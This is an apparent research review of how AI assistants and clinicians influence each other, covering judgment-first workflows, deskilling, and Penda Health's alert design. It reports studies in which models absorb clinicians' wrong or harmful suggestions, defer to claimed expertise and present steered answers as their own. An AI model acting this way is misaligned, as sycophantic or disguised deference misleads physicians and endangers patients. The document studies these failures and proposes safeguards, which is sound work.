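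The system prompt had told the AI to analyse the case by itself before considering the physician's answers, but this did not work reliably. A language model generates its reply from the whole conversation, so telling it to disregard part of the text does not remove that text's influence. The comparison was small and post hoc, and another model, GPT-4o, decided which diagnoses matched. Still, the gap between 14 complete overlaps out of 29 and 1 out of 29 is too wide to put down to chance. The AI's behaviour is an example of content steering, in which a model absorbs a professional's suggestions into an answer that it presents as its own analysis. Researchers have also studied content steering in simulations.

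If a physician gives the AI three diagnoses before it answers, its answer is no longer independent, though not necessarily worse, since the diagnoses may be right. A physician who then finds all three on the AI's list will probably take this as confirmation, even if the AI is only repeating them.

The finding may also help explain the trial's main result, in which the AI-second physicians' final decisions scored lower. Their own opinions had partly shaped the second opinion they received from the AI. They might have done better if the AI had finished its analysis before it saw their answers, but the trial had no such group. The groups also differed in their access to the comparison table, which was optional for AI-first physicians and automatic for AI-second physicians, although the system failed to display it in 10 percent of AI-second cases.

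Software can keep the model's opinion independent of the physician's by sending the model only the case and withholding the physician's view until the model has finished. But in an ordinary chat app, if the assistant asks what the physician thinks, the reply becomes part of the text it uses to write its answer. A model that reasons privately before replying could settle on an answer before it asks, but it would still see the physician's reply when writing the final version.

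### Fewer switches of both kinds

In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. An image-recognition system had estimated the likelihood of each finding from the X-ray alone, so the radiologists' opinions could not influence its estimates. Eleven radiologists saw these estimates together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording provisional answers.

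The radiologists who answered first hardly ever changed their answers. They revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. In the earlier example of 100 cases, a physician who switched in 5 percent of disagreements would go from 75 right answers to 75.5, so the assistant would make almost no difference.

The AI was right on 94 percent of findings, the radiologists who saw its estimates at once on 91 percent, and those who answered first on 90 percent. Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the right answer is most certain:

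| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's estimates at once | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first was associated with better results when the AI was wrong and worse results when it was right. The differences are small and the groups were tiny, so this is weak evidence by itself. But the pattern is what one would expect if recording a view makes people less likely to change it, whether the AI is right or wrong.

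The AI had little influence on radiologists when the stakes were high, which counts against asking for their judgment first. When it flagged a finding that called for immediate care, radiologists who saw the flag from the start marked the finding as present 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. Experts may therefore already resist anchoring on the AI in the decisions that matter most, so asking for their judgment first may help less there.

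The radiologists could also say that they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they had marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's estimates from the start wanted a second opinion 22 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who recorded their own answer first. Recording an answer made the disagreement visible, but the radiologists seem to have taken it less seriously. These percentages are uncertain because some participants never asked for a second opinion.

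Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three online experiments in which a total of 243 members of the public judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI judged 92.5 percent of the pairs correctly. In the experiment closest to judgment-first, 86 people each judged one set of pairs without the AI, one with its answer shown from the start, and one in which they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed. After recording a view, they could still often tell good advice from bad, switching in 59 percent of disagreements when the AI was right and 16 percent when it was wrong. When they answered first, their final answers were 93.2 percent correct, marginally better than the AI alone and not significantly different from their result when they saw its answer from the start.

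Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Their experiment with advice on request partly supports this. Participants requested the AI's answer for about a quarter of the pairs. Compared with other pairs where the answer appeared automatically, they did slightly worse when the AI was right and somewhat better when it was wrong, though the improvement was not significant.

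The final answers in the judgment-first experiment support the opposite conclusion. When the AI was right, participants did better if they answered first than if they saw its view at once, but when it was wrong, they did worse. Kokje and colleagues attribute the worse result to cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, so the software showed no advice and the mistake stood. Without these cases, participants did better when they answered first, but excluding them removes many of the mistakes participants made when they answered first and none of those they made when they saw the AI's view at once. The AI was also wrong on only 3 of every 40 pairs, so there is little evidence about how participants handled its mistakes. The experiment shows that judgment-first cannot help when the professional and the assistant are wrong in the same way, because there is no disagreement to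 expose.

The best-known study of cognitive forcing is Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which lay participants made choices about nutrition. It found that forcing techniques reduced reliance on wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues point out that the study combined the results of several techniques, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. As de Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, the benefit was greatest for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thought. The techniques may therefore be least effective for the people who most need prompting to think.

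Other experiments with lay participants found smaller effects or none. Fogliato and colleagues mention one by Green and Chen in which recording a prediction first marginally improved accuracy. They also mention an earlier experiment of their own, in which they detected neither anchoring nor any difference in performance.

An assistant can also ask questions that don't require the physician to decide the case, such as what worries them most. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions of this kind on 214 online participants, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained planted errors. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both, and a control group only clicked a button to continue.

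People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who imagined a failure. But neither question, nor the two together, made a significant difference compared with clicking the button. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. Participants rated the combination of both questions most helpful, although it did not perform best. An assistant's question can therefore seem useful to the person answering it without improving the decision.

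### When asking first pays off

A physician who answers first accepts fewer of the assistant's corrections and fewer of its errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the assistant is. In the earlier example, the physician alone gets 75 of 100 cases right, and the assistant can correct 18 mistakes and spoil 8 right answers. Suppose that a physician who reads the assistant's answer at once accepts 90 percent of its corrections and 70 percent of its errors. These rates are invented, because nobody can observe a switch without a recorded first answer. Suppose also that a physician who answers first accepts 60 percent of the corrections and 20 percent of the errors, which is close to what Kokje and colleagues measured.

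A weaker assistant might be right on only 10 of the 25 cases the physician gets wrong, and wrong on 15 of the 75 the physician gets right, so on its own it would get 70 of the 100 cases right.

| | Stronger assistant (85 alone) | Weaker assistant (70 alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.7) | 75 + 16.2 − 5.6 = **85.6** | 75 + 9 − 10.5 = **73.5** |
| Asks first (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.2) | 75 + 10.8 − 1.6 = **84.2** | 75 + 6 − 3 = **78** |

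With the stronger assistant, asking for the physician's answer first prevents 4 switches from a right answer to a wrong one, but it also prevents 5.4 corrections. It helps more than it hurts with the weaker assistant, preventing 7.5 wrong switches and 3 corrections. Compared with physicians who have no assistant, those who answer before reading the weaker assistant's answers get 3 more cases right, while those who read its answers at once do worse.

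The break-even point follows from the same figures. Let *C* be the number of mistakes that the assistant could correct and *W* the number of right answers that it could spoil. Asking first lowers *a* by 0.3 and *b* by 0.5, so it is better when

**0.5*W* > 0.3*C***

This is true when the assistant offers fewer than about 1.7 corrections for every error that could mislead the physician. The weaker assistant is below that threshold, at 0.67, and the stronger one is above it, at 2.25.

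The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the stronger assistant, asking first would still be better if a wrong switch did more than 1.35 times (5.4 ÷ 4) as much harm as a missed correction.

The result of the Everett trial matches what we would expect from the first column. The AI did much better than the unaided physicians, and physicians who saw its view first did slightly better than those who gave their own judgment first. If assistants continue to improve and the switch rates stay the same, asking for the professional's judgment first will lower scores by more. For the 96-point assistant, which can correct 23 mistakes and spoil only 2 right answers, the score is 94.3 if it answers at once and 88.4 if it asks first.

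But an assistant that is stronger overall can be weaker on particular questions. It may know more than the physician about drug interactions but less about the patient, because the history leaves out what the physician saw in the consulting room. A rule to always ask first, or never to, will therefore be wrong for some questions.

### Does asking first keep skills in use?

Physicians' ability to decide without the assistant matters as well as accuracy today, because if they lose it, they also lose the ability to catch the assistant's mistakes. Preventing that might justify a few missed corrections now.

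The main evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, or growths, in the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews an observational study of Polish endoscopists that Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025. According to The Hospitalist, four centres introduced AI tools for detecting polyps at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the tools were introduced.

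The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), reports that this share fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent among the 19 endoscopists. According to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune, Romańczyk was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

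In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible for the fall in detection. The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them, such as the workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed. The study team acknowledged the limits of an observational design, according to a media release on Scimex. They also told The Hospitalist that detection fell more at centres with higher starting rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled endoscopists are vulnerable. Another possible explanation is that centres with an unusually good first period tend to fall back towards their normal level anyway.

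A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and measured the share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

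| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After it was removed, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as before they used it. The experienced endoscopists' rate did not change significantly in any phase.

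The study does not settle the question. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced endoscopists were also gaining practice throughout, which could have masked some loss of skill. The two studies also measured slightly different things. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some patients while their centres were still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. Someone who expects to have the AI back for the next patient may look less carefully without having lost any skill.

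Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Detecting a polyp on live video is also very different from choosing an antibiotic or weighing testimony, so neither colonoscopy study provides much evidence about how conversation with an assistant affects professional reasoning.

No study has yet shown that asking for the professional's judgment first prevents the loss of skill. The colonoscopy tools marked suspicious areas while the endoscopist was looking, so the studies could not compare one order of work with the other. Researchers have tested cognitive forcing mainly in single sessions, as de Jong points out, and these cannot show what happens to a skill over months. To find out, researchers would have to assign some professionals to answer first and others to see the AI's view first over a long period, then test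 both groups without AI.

Regular practice at answering unaided may plausibly preserve the ability to do so, but de Jong gives a reason for doubt. People who see the same prompt repeatedly learn to respond without thinking, much as they dismiss repeated security warnings. A physician who has to enter a view forty times a day may soon just type "agree". Asking first could also weaken a skill, because professionals who reflect only when the software tells them to may lose the habit of doing it unprompted.

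Even if asking for the professional's judgment first does nothing to preserve skill, it leaves a useful record of unaided answers. The 75 percent baseline in the Everett trial came from such a record. A hospital that kept its physicians' first answers could see whether the physicians' judgment was getting worse over the years, provided they tried as hard as they would have without an AI to check their work.

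### The cost of friction

Users often dislike having to answer first, even when it takes no extra time. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who saw the AI's estimates at once averaged 189 seconds per X-ray, and those who answered first averaged 191. Yet those who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also found its advice useful for 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent, although this difference was not statistically significant. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis feels like an interruption.

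Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar problem in the study by Buçinca and colleagues, where participants tended to find the most effective techniques frustrating or cumbersome. The Everett trial is an exception, since at least 95 percent of physicians in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily job. But those physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, received $100 or $199 for an hour's work, and had no patients waiting.

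In a clinic, 92 extra seconds per case would add up to about half an hour a day for a physician who consulted the assistant about 20 patients. The trial's written cases took more than ten minutes each, so the delay on a quick question about a dose would be shorter, but also harder to justify. De Jong notes that employers who measure output have little reason to accept such delays, and that a competitor can offer the same AI without the extra step.

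In all of these experiments, the procedure or the interface fixed the order of work, yet 6 of the 43 physicians in Everett's AI-second group did not always follow it. When an assistant in a chat app asks for a physician's judgment on its own initiative, the physician can ignore the question, type "just tell me" or open a different app. It is unknown how much the question would change decisions under those conditions.

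Asking only some users for their judgment first would reduce friction. De Jong suggests that a novice may benefit from having to reason independently, while an expert who can already evaluate the AI's advice may find the delay tedious. But the system would have to assess each professional's competence, and professionals might reasonably object to that.

The switch-rate arithmetic suggests choosing by type of question instead. An operator can test the assistant on each common type, have it answer at once where it is clearly stronger than its users, and have it ask for their view first where it is not. The interaction in the opening case is in the standard references, so an assistant that recognises it should mention it straight away. Asking for the physician's view first makes more sense when the question is whether the patient is well enough to wait for a blood test, because the physician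 has examined her and the assistant has not. Asking would take little time and might prevent a wrong switch.

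## Does the professional's opinion distort the assistant's answer?

In the Everett trial, the AI listed all three of a physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had read them first, and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. Reading the physician's opinion may improve the assistant's answer, because the physician may know something the assistant doesn't, but it also makes the answer less useful as a check on that opinion.

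In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses, the physician alone gets 75 right and the assistant alone gets 80 right. Their errors are independent, so the physician is equally likely to be wrong whether the assistant is right or wrong.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Physician wrong | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

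The physician and the assistant agree in 65 of the 100 cases and are right in 60 of those, so the assistant's agreement raises the chance that the physician is right from 75 to 92 percent. By disagreeing, the assistant also flags 20 of the physician's 25 mistakes. If the assistant instead repeats whatever the physician thinks, they agree in all 100 cases, but the physician is still right in 75 and the assistant flags no mistakes.

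A physician who reads "I agree with your choice" knows that the assistant has seen the choice, and can allow for that. With content steering, the physician has no such sign. If the physician mentions a suspected blood clot in the lung, the assistant may list five diagnoses, with the clot second and a good reason for including it. To find out whether the clot would have been listed anyway, the physician would have to ask again in a new conversation without mentioning the suspicion.

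### The same cases with and without an opinion

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, made this comparison on a large scale. They used 61 case records that the New England Journal of Medicine published between January 2024 and January 2026, and eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and Llama 3.3 70B. Running some models with different amounts of reasoning gave 21 variants. Each variant listed likely diagnoses and next steps for every case, 20 times under each of three conditions:

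- **Case alone.** The model read only the patient's history and test results.
- **Expert view.** The model also read a clinician's list of diagnoses, which included the right one, and suitable next steps.
- **Misleading view.** The model read the same list without the right diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose.

Whenever the model received a clinician's view, its instructions told it to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

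The expert view raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and the misleading view lowered it by 5.4 points. All 21 variants improved with the expert view, with gains ranging from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting to 44.2 for Qwen3 without reasoning. The losses from the misleading view were statistically significant in 14 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Llama lost 17.2, while Gemini 3 Pro on high reasoning lost nothing.

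The gain from sharing an opinion is worth less to the physician than the loss, even though these averages favor sharing. The gains came in cases where the clinician had already listed the right diagnosis, so a model could achieve them by copying. The losses came in cases where the clinician had missed it and most needed the assistant to supply it. GPT-5 without reasoning included the right diagnosis in 75.5 percent of its answers when given only the case, and in 65.1 percent when also given the clinician's misleading view. About ten of every 100 physicians who had missed the diagnosis would therefore lose the correction by sharing their opinion first.

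The misleading view was also fairly mild, because it left out the right diagnosis but did not argue for a wrong one. The published cases may have been in some models' training data, which would have made those models harder to mislead. For both reasons, the loss could be larger in practice.

The models also repeated next steps that the clinicians suggested. Experienced clinicians rated how badly each of the 246 harmful suggestions in the misleading views could hurt the patient. The table gives the percentage of these suggestions that each model repeated in at least one of its 20 answers.

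| | Mild harm | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.5 | 90.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3 | 48.5 | 37.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 11.1 |

A physician who asks once would see fewer of these suggestions, since one appearance in 20 was enough to count. The figures also include steps that the model might have proposed unprompted. The effect varied greatly by model. Reading the clinician's view raised average overlap with the harmful steps by 34.2 points for GPT-4o but by no more than about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro.

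### Reducing the effect without retraining

An operator can let the model reason for longer before it answers. Longer reasoning cut GPT-5's loss after a misleading view from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, and Qwen3's from 11.7 to 3.9. It did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

Longer reasoning also made GPT-5 harder to correct. In a further experiment by Lopez and colleagues, a simulated clinician argued against the model's diagnosis. Without reasoning, GPT-5 changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one 86.4 percent of the time, and a right one to a plausible wrong one 45.7 percent of the time. With more reasoning, these figures fell to 26.3 and 6.2 percent. GPT-4o made the same changes 100 and 97 percent of the time.

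Another safeguard is a majority filter, which runs the same question through the model 20 times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Averaged over all the variants, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through fell from 32.1 to 5.3 percent, and the filter kept 73.1 percent of the helpful steps. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because the 32.1 percent counts suggestions that appeared even once in 20 answers. The filter also cannot remove errors that the model makes consistently, and GPT-4o repeated 29.6 percent of the potentially fatal suggestions in most of its answers.

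The simplest safeguard is to tell the model that the clinician is not confident. With that sentence in the prompt, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the correct diagnoses they had missed when given a misleading opinion, and they benefited no less from an expert's opinion. Under this and two similar prompts, the share of moderately harmful suggestions that the models repeated in most of their answers fell from 24.2 to 1.2 percent on average, but the share of potentially fatal suggestions repeated this often fell only from 3.7 to 2.9 percent.

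A physician who is confidently wrong, however, has no reason to type such a sentence. The operator could add it to every message, but it would be false for many users, and a physician's own confident wording might cancel its effect.

### Does a claim of expertise add to the effect?

An assistant often knows that its user is a professional because the user or the operator says so. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether the same suggestion has more influence when it comes from an expert.

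In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and six open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Mistral 3.2 Small 24B and Granite 4.1 30B. They first measured how sure each model was by asking it the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times, then offered a new, wrong option in one of three ways. The neutral wording asked the model to consider the option. In the assertive wording, the user said it was correct, and the authoritative wording attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. The models generally switched more often as the wording became more authoritative.

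On economics questions, GPT-5.4 also switched more often when it was unsure. It switched 21.9 percent of the time when its repeated answers had varied and 5.5 percent of the time when they had all been the same. Giving way when unsure is often sensible, so Guo and colleagues reserve the term "pure sycophancy" for switches from a unanimous answer. Even then, the term may be too harsh, because a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times and an expert who contradicts it may be right.

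*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and four medical models (two MedGemma and two Med42). Each of the seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases, then read a message giving a wrong diagnosis from either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the message came from clinicians than when it came from neighbours, by between 4.6 and 38.2 percentage points. Because the two messages differed in more than their source, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5-mini and changed only the description of the speaker. Its accuracy was 64.9 percent with clinicians and 71.8 percent with neighbours.

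When the models abandoned a correct diagnosis, they more often switched to a wrong one than declined to answer, which they were allowed to do. For GPT-5-mini, 87.9 percent of these wrong diagnoses were the ones the clinicians had suggested. Medical training did not protect the models. On two of the five sets of cases, all four medical models had a wider gap between clinicians and neighbours than any general-purpose model.

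Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether language models are influenced more by human experts or by other language models. They put yes-or-no questions to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. On reading comprehension, when nine experts all gave the wrong answer, the models followed them 36.5 percent of the time. When nine language models gave the wrong answer, the figure was 16 percent. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the tested models seldom changed their original answer, but 91 percent of the changes were towards the expert. When a friend replaced the expert, 40 percent of the changes were towards the friend.

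These results don't show that deferring to experts is a defect. A clinician's diagnosis is better evidence than a neighbour's, and the models had no way to detect that the researchers had made the experts wrong on purpose. Deference becomes a problem when the expert's opinion changes the answer more than it should.

### How far should the answer move?

Suppose that the assistant reads a case and gives diagnosis A 80 percent and diagnosis B 20 percent. The physician, who is right three times in four, says B. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of A:

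**(0.8 × 0.25) ÷ (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.20 ÷ 0.35 = 57 percent**

The table of 100 cases leads to the same answer. The physician and the assistant disagree in 35 of them, and the assistant is right in 20 of those 35, or 57 percent. The assistant should therefore become much less sure of A, lowering its confidence to 57 percent, but still favour it. Switching to B merely because the physician prefers it would be sycophancy.

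If the physician and the assistant tend to make the same mistakes, the physician's dissent should move the assistant less. Suppose both are right in the same 70 of the 100 cases, compared with 60 if their mistakes were independent. The assistant is then right in 10 of their 15 disagreements, and the probability of A falls only to 67 percent. A new fact can justify a much larger change. If the physician adds that the patient had a rash yesterday, and only B causes a rash, the assistant should switch to B.

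A changed answer alone does not show sycophancy, because the professional's opinion can be a good reason to change it. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayesian updating as the standard for distinguishing sycophantic changes from rational ones, and still finds sycophantic changes in several models.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) gives a test for whether revising yes-or-no answers makes a model more accurate. If *a* is the share of its first answers that are right, accuracy rises only if the share of wrong answers it changes is more than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times the share of right answers it changes. For an assistant that starts at 80 percent accuracy, the threshold is four. The physician in the example contradicts 75 percent of the assistant's wrong answers and 25 percent of its right ones, a ratio of three, so an assistant that always gave way would drop from 80 percent to the physician's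 75.

Tang and Lin tested the effect of disagreement on models' answers to 1,989 questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts. After a model had answered, a second AI assistant, either anonymous or described as a specialist in the field, gave the opposite answer without reasons. When the specialist disagreed, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy. The specialist label accounted for only part of the drop. Compared with anonymous disagreement, it lowered one model's accuracy by 5.2 points but raised another's by 2.4.

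They also tested four newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on a smaller set of questions. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points and Grok 4.5 lost 4.8, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and lost nothing. These losses probably overstate the effect of a physician's opinion, because a second assistant that always disagrees is less informative than a real colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 7.8 percent of the time, but only 1.4 percent when told that the specialist might be wrong, which fits the finding about unsure clinicians.

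More recent models also take account of how reliable a source is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The models followed a source's wrong answers more often when the prompt gave the source a better track record, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. They followed the user's mistakes about as often when only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that they were not simply trying to please the user.

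In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the answer came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27 percent for Opus 5 and 98 percent for Sonnet 5. The suggested answer was right in half of these tests. A model that resists a mistaken physician may therefore also ignore a correct one, and any training against sycophancy would have to avoid this.

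### When one opinion counts twice

Even if the assistant updates properly on the physician's opinion, it can mislead the physician by presenting the result as an independent finding. The physician in the earlier example favours B and is right three times in four, so if nothing else favours either diagnosis, the physician should start with 75 percent confidence in B, or odds of three to one. Taking the assistant's report as independent, the physician then multiplies these odds by those in the report.

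| What the assistant reports as its own finding | Physician's confidence in B afterwards |
|---|---|
| A at 80 percent, its answer before reading the physician's view | 43% |
| A at 57 percent, its answer after proper updating | 69% |
| B, which it has taken over from the physician | 92% |

Only the 43 percent figure for B is correct. The assistant's 57 percent for A already includes the physician's opinion, so a physician who combines it with their own opinion counts that opinion twice and favours B when the evidence favours A. The error is larger when the assistant reports agreement, because the physician then believes that an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time reached B independently, and becomes 92 percent sure of B.

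Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person who mistakes examples chosen to fit their own theory for independent evidence grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. In their experiment, 557 online participants tried to work out the rule behind number sequences that a GPT-5.1 chatbot showed them. Only 5.9 percent found the rule with the chatbot's default behaviour, compared with 29.5 percent when the sequences had nothing to do with the participant's guess. The participants were solving a number puzzle rather than making a diagnosis, but being careful would not protect a physician who doesn't know where the assistant's answer came from.

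### Fixing the answer before reading the opinion

The remedy is to have the assistant answer before it reads the professional's view, and then to report both its original and its revised answer. The software sends the model the case alone and saves the result. It then sends the professional's view and asks the model to reconsider. With diagnoses A and B, the final reply might be:

> From the case alone, I put A at 80 percent. You favour B, and your opinion is the only reason I now put A at 57 percent. Have you seen anything in the patient that isn't in the record?

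The physician can weigh the 80 percent as a separate opinion and knows that the 57 is not one. If the assistant had switched to B, the reply would show that it switched only after reading the physician's view. Lopez and colleagues recommend a similar "model-first" order for models that conform easily. An operator can also ask for the professional's judgment before showing the assistant's answer, so that neither anchors the other.

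Some evidence suggests that the two answers would differ often enough to be worth showing. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgments of posts about moral conflicts and unpopular opinions with their replies to users. Models that disagreed with an opinion when judging it independently often moved to partial agreement in the reply. However, such posts are very different from clinical cases, and the Everett trial did not test how this order affects physicians' decisions.

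A model can still abandon its first answer after that answer has been saved. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested five open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B-Thinking) on 500 medical questions. The models endorsed a user's false claim in 2.5 percent of conversations when the claim came with the question, and in 7.0 percent when the user made it after the model had answered correctly. These later challenges succeeded 9.0 percent of the time for users who claimed to be physicians, compared with 5.1 percent for laypeople. SycEval, an earlier study that Ping and colleagues cite, found the opposite effect of timing. Whichever result holds, a saved first answer lets the physician see whether the model has changed it.

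The model may also stick to its first answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a yes or no in a model's previous turn can shift its next answer, even when the question is different. The software could avoid this by asking for the revised answer in a new conversation that contains the case and the physician's view but not the model's first answer.

The problem is harder when the professional's view is already in the question, as in the opening case, where the physician named the antibiotic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites research by Dubois and colleagues in which sycophancy increased as users moved from asking a question to making a statement to expressing conviction. But even a tentative question includes the drug's name, and in the Lopez study the instruction not to mimic the clinician did not prevent content steering.

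Rewriting the question may work better than telling the model to ignore the professional's opinion. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models diagnosed less accurately when patients told their own stories than when the same facts came in a clinician's words. A model that gained little from being told to ignore the patient's voice reasoned better after it restated the story in clinical terms. Similarly, one model call could remove the physician's proposal and pass a neutral version of the case to a second call.

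Some opinions would remain after the rewriting because they look like facts. The history in the opening case lists a bladder infection but no urine culture, so the diagnosis is itself the physician's judgment. What the physician recorded also depends on what they suspected.

The assistant also cannot judge a proposed treatment without reading it. If the model is asked only which antibiotic would suit the patient, it might recommend a safe one and never mention potassium. The software would have to prompt the model with that question without naming a drug, save the answer, and then prompt it separately about what could go wrong with the physician's choice.

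## How should the assistant say that it disagrees?

Once an assistant has its own answer and the answer conflicts with the professional's, it still has to object in a way that the professional will notice and act on. In the opening case, the assistant could object to the antibiotic in many ways. They differ on four points:

| Choice | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| When to speak | Only about a serious error, here the potassium | About everything, including the missing urine culture and the length of the course |
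| What to say | What is wrong with the physician's plan | A different plan |
| How often | Once | Again, until the physician deals with the objection |
| How firmly | Leave the physician free to prescribe | Block the prescription until the physician responds |

Much of the evidence on these choices comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a senior colleague to consult.

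### From a button to a traffic light

In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult to its electronic patient record. Clinicians clicked a button when they wanted a language model's opinion. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months. Clinicians tended not to click when a case looked familiar. This is a weakness of any assistant that waits for a question, because people rarely ask about a mistake they don't suspect. Clinicians also preferred short answers, choosing a one-paragraph summary in 61 percent of requests and the detailed version in 15 percent.

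In January 2025, Penda changed its tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for feedback. In the new version, GPT-4o checks the record each time the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark |
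| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing |

A red alert therefore interrupts the clinician but does not block the plan. The clinician can acknowledge it and change nothing.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Its staff first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. An early version showed nothing when the model found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The model also gave too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the criteria more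 lenient.

### Fewer errors, after managers followed up

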